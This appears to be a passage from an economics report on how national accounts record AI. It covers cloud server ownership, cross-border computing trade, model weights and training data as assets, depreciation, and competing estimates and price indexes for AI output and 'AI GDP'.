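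The 2025 SNA applies this rule to the cloud. A customer with a long-term contract for a dedicated server is the server's economic owner if the customer bears the operating risk. The rule is harder to apply when an AI company reserves a large cluster of chips for five years. The AI company pays whether or not it uses the chips, which suggests a financial lease. But if the cloud company has to replace failed machines and keep the cluster running, it bears much of the operating risk, which suggests a service. The draft guidance defines cloud computing by on-demand delivery and distinguishes it from fixed-term contracts, so such a deal does not fit the standard description either.

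Company balance sheets alone don't establish who owns a server. Current accounting rules put most leases longer than a year, including operating leases, on the user's balance sheet. The lessor in an operating lease also keeps the asset on its own balance sheet, so adding up companies' assets can count the same server twice.

Some companies put assets into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own them and borrow against them. Suppose the vehicle borrows $8 billion, buys a data centre full of chips and leases it to a cloud company. If the cloud company guarantees the debt and bears the loss when the chips become obsolete, it is the economic owner, and the vehicle has in effect lent it the money. If the vehicle's investors bear the loss, the vehicle is the economic owner, and statistics may record the investment under finance or real estate instead of cloud computing.

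A data centre's building and servers can have different owners. ONS assigns each company's investment to the industry of its main activity, so a property company's data centre appears under real estate. Britain's new industry classification, which will reach the national accounts in 2031 at the earliest, will not change this. A rise in investment by real estate or finance companies could therefore be part of the AI build-out.

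A borrower that pledges chips as collateral still owns them. It keeps the chips and their depreciation on its balance sheet and adds the loan as a liability, while the lender records a financial asset. The chips move to the lender's balance sheet only if the borrower defaults and the lender takes them.

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells its servers and rents them from the buyer. If the buyer takes on the risks of owning the servers, the seller records negative investment and the buyer records an equal positive investment, so the country's total does not rise. If the seller keeps the risks, statisticians treat the deal as a loan and the servers stay on the seller's balance sheet. Either way, a company can raise billions of dollars against its servers without adding any compute or increasing the investment counted in GDP.

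### Location, ownership and use in different countries

A server can be located in one country, owned by a company in another and used by a customer in a third. Under the United Nations draft, the owner's country records the investment, and the customer's country records the use of the service. In principle, the computing is an export of the country where the data centre operates.

Suppose a French firm rents chips in Ireland from an American cloud company, whose Irish subsidiary owns the servers. The investment, capital stock and depreciation are recorded in Ireland. France records the rent as an import and an intermediate input.

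It is harder to decide which country exports the service if the French firm pays the American headquarters. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts works through a similar case in which the customer pays 100 to the headquarters, which sends 60 to the Irish subsidiary for its costs. Ideally, statisticians would record an export of 100 from Ireland to France and a dividend of 40 from Ireland to the United States. If they follow the payments instead, they will record an American export of 100 to France and an Irish export of 60 to the United States. This moves 40 of GDP from Ireland to the United States but doesn't change French GDP.

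The draft describes the ideal treatment as preferable but recommends following the payments in practice, because computing jobs move between data centres and even the provider may not know where a job ran. This is a good reason for ordinary cloud services, but a weaker one for a large training run, which needs thousands of closely connected chips and usually stays at one site or a few.

Following the payments also distorts the statistics. Several cloud companies bill from Luxembourg but have their headquarters elsewhere. If the French firm paid a Luxembourg office that passed the money to the United States, Luxembourg would record 100 of imports and 100 of exports for computing that never took place there. The draft also cites a finding that Ireland and the Netherlands produced 2 percent of OECD GDP in 2016 but 53 percent of OECD exports of computer services, and links this to companies moving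 intellectual property to low-tax countries.

Surveys have not solved the problem. When Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked member states in September 2025 how they measured cloud trade, only about half replied, and they reported serious difficulties. BEA's special questions to American multinationals had a low response rate, and some companies that only used cloud services reported themselves as providers.

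The table compares the French case with two others. In the first, a French firm puts its own servers in rented space in an Irish data centre (co-location). In the second, an American AI company trains a model on a cluster in Norway that it rents from a Norwegian company.

| | French firm rents chips | French firm uses co-location | American AI company trains abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers stand in | Ireland | Ireland | Norway |
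| Economic owner | Irish subsidiary | French firm | Norwegian company |
| Country of the user | France | France | United States |
| Country that records the investment in servers | Ireland | France | Norway |
| Service that crosses the border | Computing, from Ireland to France | Hosting, from Ireland to France | Computing, from Norway to the United States |

If the American company pays $100 million to use the Norwegian cluster, the United States imports $100 million of computing services. The same $100 million counts toward the value of the model, which is American investment because the American company owns it. The two entries cancel out, and US GDP rises only by what the company spends at home, such as researchers' wages. Norway's accounts include the servers, their depreciation and the value added from running them. An inventory of the chips on American soil would miss the cluster,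 although an American company controls what it computes.

If the AI company's own Norwegian subsidiary owns the cluster, Norway's export figures depend on whether the parent pays for the computing. Companies often move data and work between their own data centres without payment, so Norway may record an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars but no export of computing services.

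## Model weights as a produced asset

When an American company buys $100 million of computing in Norway to train a model, the import doesn't lower US GDP, because the finished model counts as American investment. If statisticians treated the training run as a current expense, nothing would offset the import, and US GDP would be $100 million lower.

A trained model resembles other capital in most respects. A company produces it and reuses it for every request without wearing it out. It can count as investment despite having no physical form, because software does too. The doubts are about how long a model lasts and how much it is worth.

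### What the 2025 SNA and BEA count

The 2025 SNA puts trained models under computer software. The United Nations draft of the chapter on capital includes AI systems in its definition of computer software. In the draft chapter on digitalisation, the United Nations encourages countries to report AI separately, as an "of which" item within software. It counts an AI system as software even if the system includes data and hardware, because software controls it. A machine with AI built in remains equipment, so the separate item would exclude the AI in a self-driving tractor.

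This classification appears to be settled. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, reviewers raised no substantive issue about whether the digitalisation chapter reflected the agreed recommendations. The OECD's *Investment* lists "computer software, including artificial intelligence systems" as a new class in the 2025 SNA. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* is a pre-edited version of the manual, so individual sentences could change in the final edition.

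Data is a separate new asset. The 2008 SNA counted databases but not the information in them (Singh 2025). The 2025 SNA also counts the information, if a producer records it digitally from observed facts or behaviour and benefits economically from using it in production. BEA's director gives the example of sensor readings that help a manufacturer predict when its machines will fail. Arora (2026) compares such data to a tractor, because owners use both for years to produce something else.

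Highfill and colleagues at BEA do not regard AI as an asset type and record its development as R&D and software. Their approach differs less from the 2025 SNA than it may seem, because both count the spending as investment. Singh's list of the few changes that affect GDP and other main totals includes data but not the new label for AI. The label mainly affects whether readers can find AI in the published tables.

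### One project under four treatments

Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on a model: $600 million on rented compute, $300 million on staff, and $100 million on contractors who collect and clean training data to its specification. All the suppliers are American, and the company sells nothing until the following year. The table shows the year of training, in millions of dollars.

| | Current expense | Research | Software only | Software and data |
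|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment recorded | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Developer's intermediate inputs | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Developer's value added | −700 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Suppliers' value added | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| GDP | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

If statisticians treat the project as a current expense, they count the developer as using up $700 million of other firms' output and producing nothing. Its negative value added cancels out the suppliers' positive value added. If they treat the project as research, they count the model as $1 billion of output, and GDP rises by that amount.

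The third column is $100 million lower because of a rule about training data. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' guidance note behind the new treatment, recommends leaving the cost of training data out of the value of AI that a company makes for itself. This works if the data appears elsewhere as an asset, as it does in the last column. A country that adopted the rule before it began counting data as an asset would leave the $100 million out of its accounts altogether.

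BEA plans to start counting data with its next comprehensive update in 2028, according to Arora. *Data investment in the UK, 2024* reports that Britain's accounts also omit raw data, though they include software, databases and R&D. Data collected for research is less affected by this omission, because its cost already counts as part of the research.

Treating training as investment also raises total GDP over the model's life. Suppose the model earns $1.5 billion from households after running costs and then becomes worthless. If training is a current expense, GDP over the whole period is $1.5 billion. If training is investment, GDP is $2.5 billion, which is $1 billion for the model plus the $1.5 billion it earned. Net domestic product is $1.5 billion in both cases, because depreciation removes the $1 billion as the model loses its value.

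### Counting the same cost twice

Training data is the easiest cost to count twice. If statisticians included the $100 million data cost in the value of the model and also recorded a data asset, the project would add $1.1 billion to GDP. The Working Group accepted that including the data would be logical, since a company selling the model would set a price that recovered the cost, but excluded it because of the risk of double counting. As a result, the same model could enter the accounts at $900 million if its maker kept it and $1 billion if its maker sold it.

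The later United Nations draft is more flexible and lets statisticians include data in the cost of an AI program if a company assembled the data only for that program and cannot reuse it. For the project in the table, they could record $1 billion of software and no data, or $900 million of software and $100 million of data. Most AI companies will probably reuse much of their data for the next model, which favours recording it separately.

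A larger error could arise if BEA counted a project as both research and software, or as neither. According to Highfill and colleagues, BEA bases its R&D estimates mainly on National Science Foundation surveys, which have identified AI research separately since 2019. The company would probably report its whole $1 billion there. If BEA also estimated $900 million of software and $100 million of data from the same staff and purchases, the project would add $2 billion to GDP. If BEA left the project out of each category on the assumption that another covered it, the project would add nothing.

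Statisticians have dealt with the boundary between research and software before. The OECD names research done while writing software as one reason why R&D investment in the national accounts differs from countries' survey totals for research spending. The boundary matters more for AI because a single project costs so much. BEA estimates that private investment in software that American organisations wrote for their own use rose from $93.0 billion in 2023 to $97.4 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). Reclassifying five $900 million models from research to software would add $4.5 billion to that total, slightly more than the whole increase that year. Anyone looking only at software investment could mistake the reclassification for growth.

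Methods that suit ordinary software can undercount AI models because they allow too little for compute. Suppose an agency estimates own-account software by doubling programmers' pay to cover other costs. The agency would value the project at $600 million, based on its $300 million of staff costs. But the project also used $600 million of compute, bringing its total cost to $900 million, so the estimate would be a third too low.

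The servers behind the rented compute counted as investment when the cloud company bought them, and their rent counts again as part of the model's cost. GDP includes both, while net domestic product corrects for the overlap by subtracting the servers' depreciation. At the illustrative rates used for the 200-megawatt campus, depreciation makes up about 62 percent of capital services. If the $600 million of rent paid only for capital services, about $370 million of it would be depreciation, and the project would raise net domestic product by about $630 million.

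### Models replaced within a year

Some models may fail the one-year test for assets. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), drawing on research by Demirer and colleagues, reports that models stay at the economic frontier, the set offering the best combination of quality and price, for only a few months. This is a reason to doubt that models last, but it doesn't directly show how long companies use them, since a model that has fallen behind the frontier can still have paying customers.

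The one-year rule produces strange results for companies that replace their models quickly. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on each model and replaces it every 14 months. Its recorded investment is about $860 million a year. If competition forces it to replace its model every 10 months, its spending rises to $1.2 billion a year, but its recorded investment falls to zero.

Statisticians could avoid this by treating each new version of a model as an extension of the last, since software investment includes later extensions as well as the original program. This is reasonable when a company continues training from existing weights, but hard to justify when it starts from scratch. They could also argue that the lasting asset is the research, because a company that retires a model's weights still has the code, the training methods and the results of its experiments, and can use them in the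 next model.

The treatment of data offers a more practical precedent. Much data is useful for less than a year, and companies often can't separate its cost from that of longer-lived data. When they can't, the United Nations draft lets statisticians count all of it as investment and assume a short average life. The draft allows this even though it overstates value added, on the grounds that an estimate of the data stock is more useful. Doing the same for models would prevent measured investment from collapsing when companies replace models faster, and the short life would keep the stock of models from growing too large.

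### Failed training runs

Suppose the developer abandoned a $400 million training run before completing a successful $1 billion one. If the work is classified as R&D, the accounts include the cost of both runs, because the United Nations draft values research with no observed market price at cost, "including the cost of unsuccessful R&D". The draft's paragraphs on software do not include this rule. A statistician who counted only the finished program would record $1 billion instead of $1.4 billion.

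The draft treats oil exploration like research, valuing it by the resources a company spends on it, whether or not the company finds anything. A company that wants a good model must expect some runs to fail, just as an oil company must expect to drill some dry wells. A failed run can also show researchers what to avoid.

The objection to counting a failed run is that GDP rises by $400 million although the run produced no usable model. Under the draft, research that brings its owner no economic benefit is also, in principle, not an asset, which conflicts with counting every failure. Including failures is still the better convention for national totals, since the revenue from successful models has to pay for them, but it is a poor guide to the value of any single model.

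### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download for free. The Working Group started from a definition of intellectual property products that covers knowledge developers can sell or use for their own benefit because legal or other protection restricts its use. The group proposed adding AI systems to the definition but kept the restriction. Under a strict reading, a $1 billion asset would become a current expense on the day the developer published the weights.

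A less strict reading makes more sense for a commercial developer, which usually publishes weights to sell something else, such as cloud computing or a larger model. The United Nations draft treats free products from businesses as part of the price of the products they help to sell. The model would then remain an asset of its maker, which still benefits from it. A licence that forbids some uses would also count as legal protection. For research that a government acquires, the benefit can be the public service it provides, so a model from a government laboratory could qualify too.

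Companies that download free model weights acquire no asset in the national accounts. Suppose 1,000 firms would each have paid $1 million for a permanent copy of a model. If they buy it, the accounts record $1 billion of software investment by those firms. If they download a free model that does the same work, the accounts record only what they spend on adapting it, and any resulting growth in output appears as higher total factor productivity.

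### Cheap copies of expensive models

In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a better model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Suppose a competitor copies the $1 billion model this way and spends $10 million on answers, $15 million on compute and $5 million on staff.

The copy is worth $30 million in the accounts, 3 percent of the original's value, even if it does nearly all the same work. A price index that tracked the cost of a given level of ability could correct this in real terms, since that cost would have fallen by up to 97 percent. But BEA's index for custom and in-house software barely fell between 1997 and 2017. With an index like that, the copy would count as a much smaller quantity of software than the original.

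The copy probably also reduces the value of the original, because customers now have a cheaper alternative. Statisticians would still record the original in the official stock at its cost less the usual depreciation, unless they learned of the loss and changed their assumptions.

A smaller problem is that it is unclear whether the purchased answers count as data, because the definition covers information from observing phenomena and these answers come from another model. The classification does not affect GDP. If the answers are data, the accounts show $10 million of data and $20 million of software. If they are an input used once, statisticians may include the $10 million in the cost of the software.

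### Licences and weights held abroad

A developer can also let a cloud company host its weights. If the licence allows the cloud company to copy the model and makes it responsible for distribution and support, the deal counts in the national accounts as a sale of part or all of the original. A $200 million licence would move $200 million of assets from the developer to the cloud company. A customer who pays by the token buys a service and gets no copy of the model.

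If the buyer is a foreign affiliate, the asset leaves the country. Suppose the American developer sells its weights to an Irish subsidiary for $1 billion as soon as training ends. The United States then records a $1 billion export and no net investment in the weights, so US GDP is the same as if the developer had kept them. Ireland records $1 billion of investment and $1 billion of imports, so its GDP does not change either.

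The transfer affects GDP later, if the subsidiary sells access to the model. The profit then counts in Irish GDP, although American staff built the model. The United States records the profit only as income from abroad, which GDP excludes. If the developer sent the file without a sale or payment, statisticians might not learn that ownership had changed.

Such transfers can be large. Ireland's R&D investment fell from 11.4 percent of GDP in 2023 to 5.1 percent in 2024, according to the OECD, because multinational companies moved intellectual property out of the country as they reorganised. Spending on research done in Ireland barely changed, going from 1.5 to 1.4 percent of GDP. A country's AI investment could swing in a similar way just because a company moved legal ownership of its weights into or out of the country.

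### Cost and market value

Statisticians are supposed to value software made in-house at the price it would sell for, and to use its production cost only if they cannot estimate that price. For model weights, production cost will usually be the only option, because developers rarely sell a model outright.

The model's value to its owner could be quite different from its cost. Suppose the $1 billion model will earn $900 million in its first year, $500 million in its second and $200 million in its third, after running costs. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those earnings have a present value of $1.38 billion when training ends. If a competitor's better model took all the customers after six months, the original would have been worth less than half its cost. The United Nations draft accepts the present value of future benefits as a way to value one kind of digital asset, the lasting content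 that households create for online platforms and earn money from. Using this method for model weights would make GDP depend on forecasts of AI revenue.

Cost has the advantage that accountants can check it. It may also be a reasonable measure of the models' value for the industry as a whole. If developers compete and judge their prospects correctly, they will keep spending until the average project, including failures, is worth about what it costs. This argument is weaker in a boom, when investors may expect too much, and for a company with few competitors, whose models may be worth much more than they cost.

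The cost of a model also depends on who owns the servers. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply that cloud companies' posted rents for AI racks are several times the yearly cost of owning and running them. Suppose half of the project's $600 million of rent is a premium caused by the shortage of chips. A company that trained an identical model on its own servers would record $700 million instead of $1 billion if the servers were valued at their user cost. Measured investment in models would therefore fall if developers moved training from rented servers to their own, or if the shortage ended.

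### How fast models lose value

The official depreciation rates come from older kinds of intellectual property. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* divides BEA's depreciation figures by the year-end stock of each type of business asset. In 2024, depreciation was 24.4 percent of the stock of intellectual property, compared with 13.7 percent for equipment and 2.8 percent for structures. The intellectual property figure is an average across software, R&D, and artistic works such as films, so it hides differences between them.

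The model with three years of earnings loses value much faster. Its remaining earnings are worth $620 million after one year, 55 percent less than at the start, and $180 million after two. If statisticians valued the model at its $1 billion cost and applied the 24.4 percent rate, they would record $760 million after one year and $570 million after two. They would understate its value at first, but by the end of the second year their figure would be about three times what its remaining earnings are worth.

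The depreciation rate strongly affects the stock of models. If developers spent the same amount every year, the stock would eventually be 2.7 times as large at 24.4 percent as at 55 percent. If their spending doubled every year, it would be only about 1.5 times as large, because most of the stock would be new. The rate also affects net domestic product. Software depreciation was running at $706 billion a year in the second quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *All Domestic Sectors; Consumption of Fixed Capital, Nonresidential Software* (2025). For $50 billion of new models, first-year depreciation would be about $15 billion higher at 55 percent than at 24.4 percent, a difference of about 2 percent of that total.

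The United Nations draft, by contrast, calls a long service life appropriate for AI that learns from experience, because learning can extend its usefulness at no cost. The Working Group's example is the clothing service Stitch Fix, whose AI makes better recommendations as it gets more data on which items customers keep. The advice suits that system better than large language models, which usually answer requests with fixed weights. Developers mostly put what they learn from a model's use into the next model, which makes the old one obsolete sooner.

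Evidence on how long models stay at the frontier supports a shorter service life, but it measures competition between models rather than what customers pay for. A company that has built a product around a model may keep using it long after a better one appears. Developers' monthly revenue for each model would measure its service life directly.

### BEA's study of data as an asset

BEA has estimated how treating data as an asset changes growth accounting. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) estimated how much each industry invested in its own data and databases from 1997 to 2024. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) added those estimates to the joint BEA and BLS production account for 2002 to 2024.

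They valued data at the cost of planning, recording, digitising, organising and storing it. They excluded the cost of analysing data, as well as purchased data and data used in research, which the accounts already treat as assets. They added each industry's new investment to its output and calculated the capital services of data in 63 industries. The table shows average contributions to yearly GDP growth, in percentage points.

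| Source of growth | Published accounts | With data as an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| Communications equipment | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| Software | 0.194 | 0.182 |
| Own-account data and databases | 0 | 0.153 |
| Research and development | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| Other capital | 0.419 | 0.404 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| Total growth | 2.203 | 2.275 |

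Counting data raises the contribution of information technology capital, including data, from 0.380 to 0.513 percentage points a year, an increase of about one-third. The contributions of hardware and software fall slightly because some of the income previously assigned to them is now assigned to data. Measured GDP growth rises by 0.07 points a year. Measured total factor productivity growth falls by 0.02 points because the contribution of inputs rises by more than output growth does.

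The effect varies between industries. Measured productivity growth falls most in oil and gas extraction, computer systems design, computer manufacturing and publishing, which includes software publishers. Samuels and colleagues suggest that the accounts had credited these industries with productivity gains that came from data. Measured productivity growth rises in education and legal services, where the newly counted output of data grew faster than the inputs.

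The one-third figure is much more impressive than the change in GDP growth. The estimates are experimental and depend on the assumption that data is worth what it cost. Samuels and colleagues simplified the official method by using 10 broad asset classes instead of about 100 and a constant depreciation rate for each.

The study has little direct bearing on AI companies' training data, because it leaves out data used in research. If BEA already counts the project's $100 million as R&D, GDP should not change when data becomes an asset in 2028. GDP should rise by $100 million only if the data was previously counted as a current expense, so BEA will need to know how each project was counted. Arora's announcement covers data and does not mention a separate line for AI. The OECD does not expect enough countries to have data on the 2025 SNA basis for comparisons until around 2030.

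## Measuring the output of AI models

Valuing a model at cost records what its developer spent, but not how much work the model does afterwards. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tries to estimate that work for the whole United States. By its estimate, spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, discloses that he also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

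### From electricity to spending

No official statistic measures the amount of AI computing, so Korinek and McKelvey start with an outside estimate of how much electricity AI data centres use. They combine it with data on how much power each type of chip draws and how common each type is to calculate how many hours each type ran. They then multiply those hours by the price of renting that type of chip.

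Suppose a data centre uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours to run one H100 for an hour, including cooling, and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Each megawatt-hour of electricity then implies 667 chip-hours and about $1,300 of spending. Companies that own their chips pay no rent, so part of this spending is an estimate of what they would have paid.

Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price they found for each type of chip and hold it constant. Measured spending therefore rises when companies run more chips or newer ones, but not when a shortage raises rental prices. They assume that half of companies' computing goes to inference and half to training and research, because there is almost no data on the actual split.

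| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute ($ billion) | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Physical compute (million H100-equivalents) | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 |
| Growth in spending | | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted inference | | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted training | | 782% | 788% |
| Growth in both combined | | 2,290% | 2,271% |

As a cross-check, worldwide spending was also estimated from chip sales. It grew by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. The 2025 rate is reasonably close to the American one, but the 2024 rate is not. If both 2024 rates were right, the American share of the world's AI computing would have fallen by more than a third in a single year, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

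### From spending to output

To turn inference spending into output, Korinek and McKelvey need a price index for tokens. Their prices come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models. The data give the lowest price per million tokens in each tier of models, with tiers based on scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Korinek and McKelvey average the monthly price changes across tiers, using the same formula as BEA, and chain them together. The price of a token of given capability fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens after a year.

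The length of models' answers to benchmark questions also grew about 2.2-fold a year. The price per token fell 35-fold a year, and dividing 35 by 2.2 shows that the price per answer fell about 16-fold. That is a fall of about 94 percent a year, compared with 97 percent for tokens. Inference spending rose 2.45-fold in 2024. Dividing that by 0.063, the fraction of the old price per answer that remained, gives about 39 times as much output, which is the 3,798 percent increase in the table.

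One measure of training output relies on an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Physical compute grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and each unit produced about 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, so by this measure training output grew 8.8-fold.

The combined growth of 2,290 percent comes from the simple average of the two multiples, 39 and 8.8. The type of average matters because the growth rates are so far apart. If spending on both is equal and the weights are kept up to date, BEA's formula gives a result close to the geometric mean, which is a multiple of 18.5, or growth of about 1,750 percent.

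### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a new total, "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island, while people, power stations and chip factories are elsewhere. AI GDP is the island's GDP, which is the value of the models it builds for itself and the AI services it sells, minus the inputs it brings in. Chips do not change AI GDP when they arrive because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports, as foreign servers are in the US accounts.

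The 2025 figure combines $110 billion of training, which counts as investment in models, and $164 billion of AI services, estimated at 1.5 times the cost of the computing. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity, $11 billion for the staff who build and run the services and $0.4 billion for data-centre workers leaves about $250 billion, up from $42 billion in 2023.

Official GDP already includes much of this $250 billion in the value of cloud services, software and the products of firms that use AI, so adding the two would count that part twice. The $250 billion is also gross of depreciation. At the illustrative rates for a 200-megawatt campus, roughly half of it would go to replacing chips.

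They estimate that real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent a year. It grew faster than AI production because the 1.5 markup gives more weight to inference, the faster-growing half, and because the electricity and labour they subtract grew much more slowly. In 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, more than US GDP that year. That level has no practical meaning, because customers would not have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. BEA warns that chained-dollar levels overstate the importance of computers, and this is an extreme case.

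### Rival price indexes

The 94 percent fall in prices accounts for most of the growth in inference output. Other researchers have measured token prices differently. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed benchmark score. It found that the price of matching GPT-4, a 2023 model, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmark scores it tracked, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

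Price indexes that cover the whole market show slower declines. The OECD reports that its quality-adjusted index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 50 percent a year. An earlier version, published in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), fell by 80 percent over two years.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a hedonic index from 21,024 listed prices. It uses 4,605 benchmark scores to give each model a single capability score, then estimates how the price of a given level of capability changed. That price fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95 percent interval, 10 to 59 percent). An index that followed the same models from month to month fell by only 7 percent a year, because sellers rarely cut the prices of existing models and instead introduced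 better ones at similar prices.

| Index | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey, per token | Cheapest model in each capability tier | 97% |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model reaching a fixed score | 89% to 99.9% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 80% to 90% |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted index of language models | about 50% |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listed models at constant capability | 40% |
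| Zhu, matched models | The same models from month to month | 7% |

Korinek and McKelvey argue that their main finding of extremely fast growth survives reasonable changes in assumptions, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the price index. With Zhu's 40 percent fall in the price per token and answers 2.2 times as long, the price of an answer would have risen by about 32 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey's spending figures would then imply that inference output grew by about 84 percent in 2025, more slowly than spending, instead of 3,754 percent.

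The slower index is not clearly the right one, because it gives every listed model equal weight, however few people use it. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price fell by about 86 percent without weights and 95 percent when weighted by use, close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace. Zhu also cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

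The fall in AI prices may also have slowed. Zhu's index did not decline between January and July 2026. Half of its total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several market measures of AI prices had begun to fall. The trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the fall in one of them to a split between frontier models, which few firms can afford, and cheaper everyday ones. A shift towards cheaper models can lower the average price customers pay even if no model's price falls.

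### The cheapest listed price

Suppose the cheapest model in a tier costs $1.00 per million tokens in January, and a competitor launches an equally capable one at $0.50 in February. The tier's price in Korinek and McKelvey's index halves, even if every customer stays with the older model.

Many customers stay with more expensive models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but always accounted for less than 30 percent of token use. Buyers evidently value something the scores leave out, such as reliability or how well a model suits their work. The average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, partly because they moved to better models. This does not show that quality-adjusted prices were flat, but customers saved much less than the index implies.

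The price data also cover only a small part of the output. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to generative models, the market that OpenRouter serves, had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025. That is about a twentieth of the $164 billion of AI services in AI GDP. The rest includes chatbots and AI that companies run inside their own products. If prices for the rest fell more slowly, the growth estimate is too high.

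### Benchmark scores and economic value

To build a price index, statisticians need to know how much better one model is than another, not only which is better. Demirer and colleagues warn that a rise in a benchmark index from 20 to 21 may be worth more or less to users than a rise from 60 to 61.

Zhu was able to check nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in his capability scale, and six showed patterns consistent with models having seen the test questions during training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998). But it changed the gaps between models so much that the price decline slowed from 59 to 32 percent a year in the version of the index that takes the scores at face value. Estimates of how fast AI output is growing could therefore differ widely even when the ranking of models is almost the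 same.

Even an accurate test score may not match what users gain. The blog Conversable Economist, commenting on the estimates, notes that beyond a certain point, extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users. If so, a 2,000 percent increase in quality-adjusted output would not raise value by the same percentage. A review note, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, recommends reading the growth figures as signals of productive capacity. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain and describe their figures as capturing potential. "AI capacity" would therefore be a better name than "AI output" for what they measure.

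### Margins and the equal split

Korinek and McKelvey calculate spending from the cost of computing but deflate it with the prices that customers pay. This is valid only if sellers' profit margins stay about the same. If sellers charged three times the cost of computing at the start of a year and one and a half times at the end, lower margins would account for a factor of two in the 16-fold fall in price, and the cost of an answer would have fallen only 8-fold. Inference output would then have grown about 20-fold instead of 39-fold.

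They consider stable margins plausible because other researchers found that AI companies earn positive but modest margins on inference. But margins that are modest at one time may have been higher earlier, because competition from open models gives sellers a reason to cut them.

The equal split between inference and training matters less, provided it stays the same from year to year. If 70 percent of computing went to training, combined growth in 2024 would be about 1,700 percent. If 30 percent did, it would be about 2,900 percent. A change in the split has a larger effect on the separate growth figures for inference and training. If inference rose from 40 to 60 percent of computing in 2024, spending on it would have grown 3.7-fold, and its output 58-fold. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, could cause such a change. The OECD notes that they use far more tokens per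 task, which could also raise the effective cost of using AI while the price of each token falls.

### Better AI as an intermediate input

Suppose an engineering firm spends $100,000 a year on AI services and sells $1 million of designs to final customers. The next year, the same money buys AI that is twice as good, but the firm sells the same designs. With full quality adjustment, the AI company's real output rises by $100,000. The engineering firm's real inputs rise by the same amount, so its real value added falls from $900,000 to $800,000, and GDP does not change. If the better AI lets the firm produce 3 percent more designs, GDP rises by $30,000.

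Better intermediate inputs raise GDP only as far as they lead to more or better final products. The rest of the work often limits the gain. If drafting takes a fifth of the hours on a legal case, a model that drafts perfectly and instantly can raise output per hour by at most 25 percent. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) similarly argues that large price falls may bring modest gains if firms mainly use AI for tasks that do not hold back production.

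Some AI output counts directly toward GDP, such as household subscriptions, exports and training. If the price index for these fell faster, measured real GDP growth would rise even if nothing else changed.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all their measured quality gains had passed directly into final output, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. A rough calculation from their published totals gives similar figures. AI production was about 0.13 percent of GDP in 2023, so a 24-fold increase is worth about 3 percent of GDP at 2023 prices, but only about 0.3 percent at 2024 prices, because AI had become much cheaper. Averaging the two, as BEA's formula does, gives about 1.7 points for 2024, and the same method gives about 3.9 for 2025. Updating the weights monthly instead of yearly would reduce these estimates to about 0.6 and 1.4 points.

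Under the yearly method, training accounts for about 0.3 points in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025. The rest comes from inference, and assumes that firms using AI produce as much extra output as the fall in token prices implies. For example, a doubling in the quality of the engineering firm's AI would have to raise its design sales by $100,000. Firms also need staff, approvals and customers to produce and sell more, so the true effect on growth was probably far below the upper bound.

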